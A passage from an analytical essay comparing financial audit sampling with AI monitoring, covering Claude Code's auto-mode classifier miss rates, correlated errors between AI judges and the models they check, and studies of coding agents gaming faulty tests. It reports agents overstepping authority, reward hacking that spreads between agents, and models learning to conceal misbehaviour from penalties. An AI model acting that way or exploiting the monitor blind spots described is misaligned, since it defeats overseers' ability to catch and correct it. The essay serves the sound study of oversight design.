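The second stage clears about 95 percent of the false alarms, but also about 11 percent of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

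Anthropic calls 17 percent "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The test also includes only actions that somebody noticed, because an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would correctly block about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 safe actions. This low precision is tolerable because the agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code prompts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

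In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one of the approval requests was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had seen at least 50 requests rejected the dangerous command only about 5 percent of the time.

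The study also provides a rare measurement of how often people and the classifier miss the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5 percent), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (about 15 percent). The commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch, so asking these testers to check what auto mode had passed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

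The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so developers protecting their own data might do better. But real users now accept 97 percent of requests, and many are probably clicking without reading. Auto mode is clearly better than approving commands unread, but it is less clearly better than having someone read each one carefully, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

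Other tests gave very different miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, though Anthropic warns that this is not the rate on real traffic. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, summarises a stress test in which 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority went through. Even among the kinds of actions that the classifier screens, about 70 percent went through. This second-hand summary deserves little weight, but it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on which actions the testers choose.

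At Gusto, a payroll firm, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But these blocks could all be false alarms, because with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong block.

### Misses on live traffic

The miss rates above come from test sets. Anthropic hasn't published a live miss rate for Constitutional Classifiers or auto mode, and neither the Gemini paper nor the GPT-5 card gives one. Two other sets of published figures come from live traffic, but they aren't miss rates.

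In May and June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them again for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The model found such harm in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because the percentages depend on how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode. If each mode had 63 harmful sessions, all of them flagged, the percentages would still be 6.3 and 2.4 if the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode ones in total. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the systems didn't flag.

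OpenAI estimates how often a new model will break its content rules. For the GPT-5.6 card, it drew a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and graded the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would violate the harassment policy. The random sample is a strength because it includes conversations that no safeguard had flagged. But a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would produce about 10 flags per 100,000 even if no response violated the policy. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The forecast also covers responses before other safeguards act, so it doesn't show how much those safeguards miss.

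To measure how much its graders miss in live traffic, a company would need people to read a large random sample of what the graders passed. Privacy agreements can prevent this. For example, OpenAI has agreed not to keep the model's responses for some business customers. Its graders still screen those responses for biological and chemical risks as the model produces them, but nobody can sample them later.

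### Error rates and audit samples under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error (Article 15). Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break the accuracy indicators down by official language.

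An "error rate" for moderation may cover only wrongful removals. If a platform removes a million posts automatically and 3 percent of the removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed 30,000 posts, but the 3 percent does not measure how many harmful posts stayed up. The figure could also be too low if the platform counts only removals it reversed on appeal, since many users never appeal.

The largest platforms must also pay for independent audits of their compliance. Firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte carry out these audits and must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", the same standard as in a financial audit (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, *Doing Audits Right?*, 2025). The EU's detailed rules allow sampling, but auditors must justify the size of their samples and how they chose them, and should aim to minimise the risk of missing a breach.

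If an auditor tests 25 items from any population larger than 250, that might be enough to check a simple control, such as whether the platform gives users a reason when it removes a post, but it is far too few to check a published error rate. If the true rate is 3 percent, the auditor has a 47 percent chance of finding no errors, and if it is 6 percent, the chance is still 21 percent. Measuring a 3 percent rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 items. The EU has 24 official languages, so a sample of 25 contains about one item per language and would leave the figures for each language almost unchecked.

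The result also depends on when the auditor draws the sample. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples of everything users upload from samples of what remains after moderation. A sample of all uploads can reveal both wrongful removals and misses, if people judge each post without knowing what the grader decided. A sample taken after moderation can reveal only misses, because it contains no removed posts. Outside researchers usually have access only to the posts that remain, so an auditor who wants to check for wrongful removals has to get the removed posts from the platform. Even then, the correct decision isn't always clear, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a post breaks the law or the platform's rules.

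## How far financial auditing and AI monitoring can be compared

The formulas for samples and graders work equally well for invoices and conversations. But they assume that people can tell a bad item from a good one and that the records include every item. Auditors and AI companies meet these assumptions to different degrees. The two fields also differ in how much damage one bad item can do and how soon someone has to catch it.

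### Deciding whether an item is bad

Two auditors who compare an invoice with a shipping record will nearly always agree on whether the quantities match. People agree less about whether a conversation is harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges with AI models. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They gave the same label to 93 percent of the exchanges, but mainly because most were clearly harmless. Of the 171 exchanges that at least one of them marked as harmful, both marked only 93.

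The first person labelled 15.3 percent of the exchanges harmful, and the second labelled 9.8 percent harmful. The sampling error for 1,050 items is only about two percentage points either way, so the choice of labeller affects the result more than the choice of sample. Grading every exchange would remove the sampling error but not the disagreement between the labellers.

Disguised requests are especially hard to label. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from a public safety dataset and agreed with the original labels on 72.5 percent of them. They changed 18.7 percent of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7 percent of the other prompts.

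Much of accounting also depends on judgement, not just on matching documents. A company has to estimate how many customers will never pay, and no document can confirm the estimate at the time. A CAQ alert for 2013 audits listed such estimates among the areas auditors should consider. For revenue, the CAQ (2014) told auditors to get evidence of delivery, but also to weigh qualitative considerations when evaluating written disclosures. Identifying fraud takes judgement too, because fraud depends on intent. An invoice dated a day early could be a mistake or an attempt to move revenue into the previous year, and the ledger entry looks the same in both cases.

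Some AI behaviour is fairly easy to check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI coding agents problems that included one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. An agent whose code passed that test had probably cheated, so a simple program could flag it. In the first experiment, 78 percent of the flags were real cheats, and after Vaid revised the program, at least 99 percent were. Language models, rather than people, confirmed the flags. Checking what an agent did can therefore be much like matching invoices, while judging harm in a conversation is more like reviewing an estimate.

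### Small errors and single serious actions

Auditors tolerate errors that are too small to matter. The AICPA (2024), the professional body for American accountants, objected when a draft fraud standard seemed to require work on every suspected fraud, including "clearly inconsequential" ones. It argued that auditors should focus on areas where a material misstatement is more likely.

Tolerating some errors makes sense for amounts of money. A thousand errors of £10 come to at most £10,000, which hardly matters if materiality is £500,000. But an AI agent that deletes the only copy of a database does serious damage in one action, even if all its other actions were fine.

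A sample is unlikely to include a single bad item unless it covers most of the items. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one bad action among a million, people would have to check 950,000 of them. A grader that checks every action and catches 90 percent of the bad ones is as likely to find it as people who check 900,000. For the most dangerous actions, the case for grading everything is therefore stronger in AI monitoring than in most auditing.

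The difference between the fields is one of degree. A single contract can exceed materiality, so auditors often test every item above a certain amount. Many AI faults, such as rude or slightly inaccurate answers, matter mainly if they are common, and a sample can measure well how common they are. An AI company could copy the auditors by checking every action that can delete data or move money and sampling the rest. However, auditors can see the size of an invoice at once, while the danger of an action may be clear only after someone examines it.

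### Testing afterwards and blocking at once

Auditors do much of their testing after the transactions have taken place, when more evidence is available. For example, a customer's payment in January helps show that a debt recorded in December was real. A grader that blocks an AI's response has to decide without such later evidence, because the response may already have caused harm if the grader waits too long.

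An automated grader doesn't always need the whole response, though. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete responses and then tested them on only the beginnings. With the first 30 percent of a response, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95 percent of their score on complete responses, using a measure that combines precision and catch rate. Early detection is useful for stopping a long set of dangerous instructions, but less useful for an agent's commands, which can do all their harm at once.

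An automated grader that blocks actions before they run is more like a company's internal control than an audit. For example, a payment system might refuse any invoice without a matching order, and auditors would later test a few dozen payments to see whether the system worked. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI plans to move from reviewing its coding agents' actions afterwards to blocking high-risk ones before they run. The monitor would then be a control, and people would still need to audit it by checking a random sample of the actions it allowed.

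### Items missing from the records

Full-population testing covers only recorded items, so even a perfect grader would miss a debt that nobody entered in the ledger or an agent's work that nobody logged. This problem is separate from whether the company altered the records it did supply.

The missing items may also be unusual. According to IT Brief UK, the small share of OpenAI's internal agent traffic that its monitor doesn't cover comes mainly from custom or local setups. Suppose a company's agents complete ten million logged items of work and another 10,000 that aren't logged. If 1 in 10,000 of the logged items is bad but 1 in 100 of the unlogged ones is, the unlogged 0.1 percent contains about 9 percent of all the bad items.

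Auditors look for omissions by starting from a different set of records. To find unrecorded sales, they can take a list of shipments and check that each has an invoice. An AI company could take its records of computer use and check that the monitor read a log of every agent session. Auditors have an advantage because banks, customers and suppliers keep their own records of the same transactions. An AI company may hold the only record of what its agents did internally. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer has no record.

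### Graders that share the model's mistakes

Auditors are supposed to be independent of the companies they audit, and many countries restrict them from auditing books they kept themselves. An AI monitor is often a model much like the one it checks, so it may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

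An AI judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlations were 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71 percent and a larger Llama model at 67 percent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 percent. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations do not establish a cause.

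Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Anthropic's tests suggested that graders of different kinds share fewer errors, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built only to make decisions, such as Jev.

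Choosing a monitor from another model family may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used probes to read whether pairs of models internally represented claims as true. The shared error rate, meaning the share of false claims that both models represent as true, depends on each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors, as in the formula for cascades. Pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but their shared error rate was only slightly lower (8.9 versus 9.8 percent). With another kind of probe, it was slightly higher (8.9 versus 8.4 percent).

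If two graders each accept 10 percent of false claims, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Cutting both error rates from 10 to 8 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, has about the same effect. A company may therefore do just as well to look for a more accurate monitor as for one whose errors are less correlated.

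Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They test two models on a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Bookkeepers similarly check that total debits equal total credits. Unequal totals prove there is an error, but some errors leave the totals equal. Likewise, the check on models misses the error when both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

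Adding more judges is not an easy solution. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges on one language task, while human raters were equivalent to 5.79. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

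A model that checks its own work is the closest equivalent to a company that audits its own books. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code and rated whether it was correct. When they rated it in a new conversation, they scored working code above faulty code 99 percent of the time. This fell to 89 percent when they rated the code in the same response in which they wrote it. Developers can avoid much of this bias by moving the check to a new conversation, but they might not notice it if they test the monitor only on ready-made examples, because the bias is much weaker for work the model didn't produce.

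A monitor that is similar to the model it checks also has an advantage. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves that a monitor loses information if it misjudges how the other model's reasoning leads to its answers, and that a model monitoring itself avoids this loss. Auditors likewise do better work when they know the client's business. Also, most of the evidence on shared errors comes from questions with correct answers, and a monitor that makes the same factual mistakes as an agent might still recognise that the agent has deleted the wrong files.

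### Checks that nobody can predict

People can learn to get around a fixed test. If an auditor visits the same warehouses every year, a dishonest manager can invent stock at the others. The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, therefore requires audits to be partly unpredictable. A revised version applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026 (IAASB, 2025). Under the revision, auditors should vary the type and timing of their tests as well as the size of their samples, according to a comparison by the website ciferi. For example, an auditor might count the stock at a different warehouse without notice.

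AI companies have similar reasons to vary their checks. Users can reword a request until it passes, and penalties can teach AI models to conceal misbehaviour, as Vaid notes. Nobody can arrange to stay out of a random sample, so even a small one can reveal what the automated grader misses, though it catches few people.

*Tax Administration* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the US tax agency, the IRS, scores individual returns to help choose which to audit. If the IRS learned only from audits of high-scoring returns, it would find out little about evasion in the rest. It therefore also audits a random selection and uses the results to update the scoring formula for every return.

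These results go out of date. A later GAO report, also called *Tax Administration*, found that the IRS was still relying on a compliance study from the late 1980s. To replace it, the agency reviewed about 47,000 randomly selected returns for 2001, fewer than 1 in 2,000 of those filed.

Random audits are also more thorough than most audits. The IRS closed about 626,000 audits of individuals in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. It conducted 85 percent of them by mail, and these typically covered only one or a few items on a return. The random programme examines far fewer people in much more depth. An AI company could similarly have experts read a few random conversations closely, then use their labels to retrain the grader or move its threshold. Both methods burden people who did nothing wrong, since honest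 taxpayers have to go through an audit and ordinary users lose some privacy.

The method depends on how the agency draws the sample. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS had not fully documented the AI models that help select returns for this programme. A model can favour suspicious items without biasing the results, as Pinterest's does, but only if every item has a known chance of selection. Nobody can work out those chances later without good records.

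### Violations that spread between neighbours

Reviewers often find it easier to check items in groups, such as all the invoices from one branch or all the conversations of one user. This weakens a sample if bad items also come in groups, which they often do. One clerk who misunderstands a rule can get hundreds of entries wrong.

Vaid found that cheating clustered strongly among AI agents. The study used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

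Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items drawn from each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Suppose reviewers check all 256 agents in each of ten networks, or 2,560 agents, and ρ is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.05, or 13.75, so the sample is worth only about 186 agents drawn at random from many networks. (Hossain and colleagues used the same formula for judges. Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.206 have a design effect of 2.85, so they are worth about 3.5 independent ones.)

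Which networks reviewers check can also matter a lot. In Vaid's study, none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem involved cheating. Reviewers who checked only the networks working on that problem would have concluded that the agents never cheated. The amount of clustering probably depends on the model too. All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing a teammate cheat successfully.

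Grading every agent removes the design effect along with the rest of the sampling error. It also lets reviewers see how violations spread. A random sample of 1 percent of agents has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both members of any particular pair of neighbours. With full coverage, reviewers who confirm that one agent cheated can next check its neighbours, which are far more likely to have cheated than other agents. However, a grader that can't recognise a particular way of cheating may miss it in every agent it spreads to.

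Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in their team's records cheated too. In a third experiment, Vaid added a line to the records saying that an audit had overturned a cheat's acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. This cut copying only from 96 to 68 percent. An auditor can safely leave a false invoice on file after correcting the accounts, but a company that runs teams of agents may need to remove rejected work from the agents' shared records. Vaid has not yet tested whether that would stop the copying.
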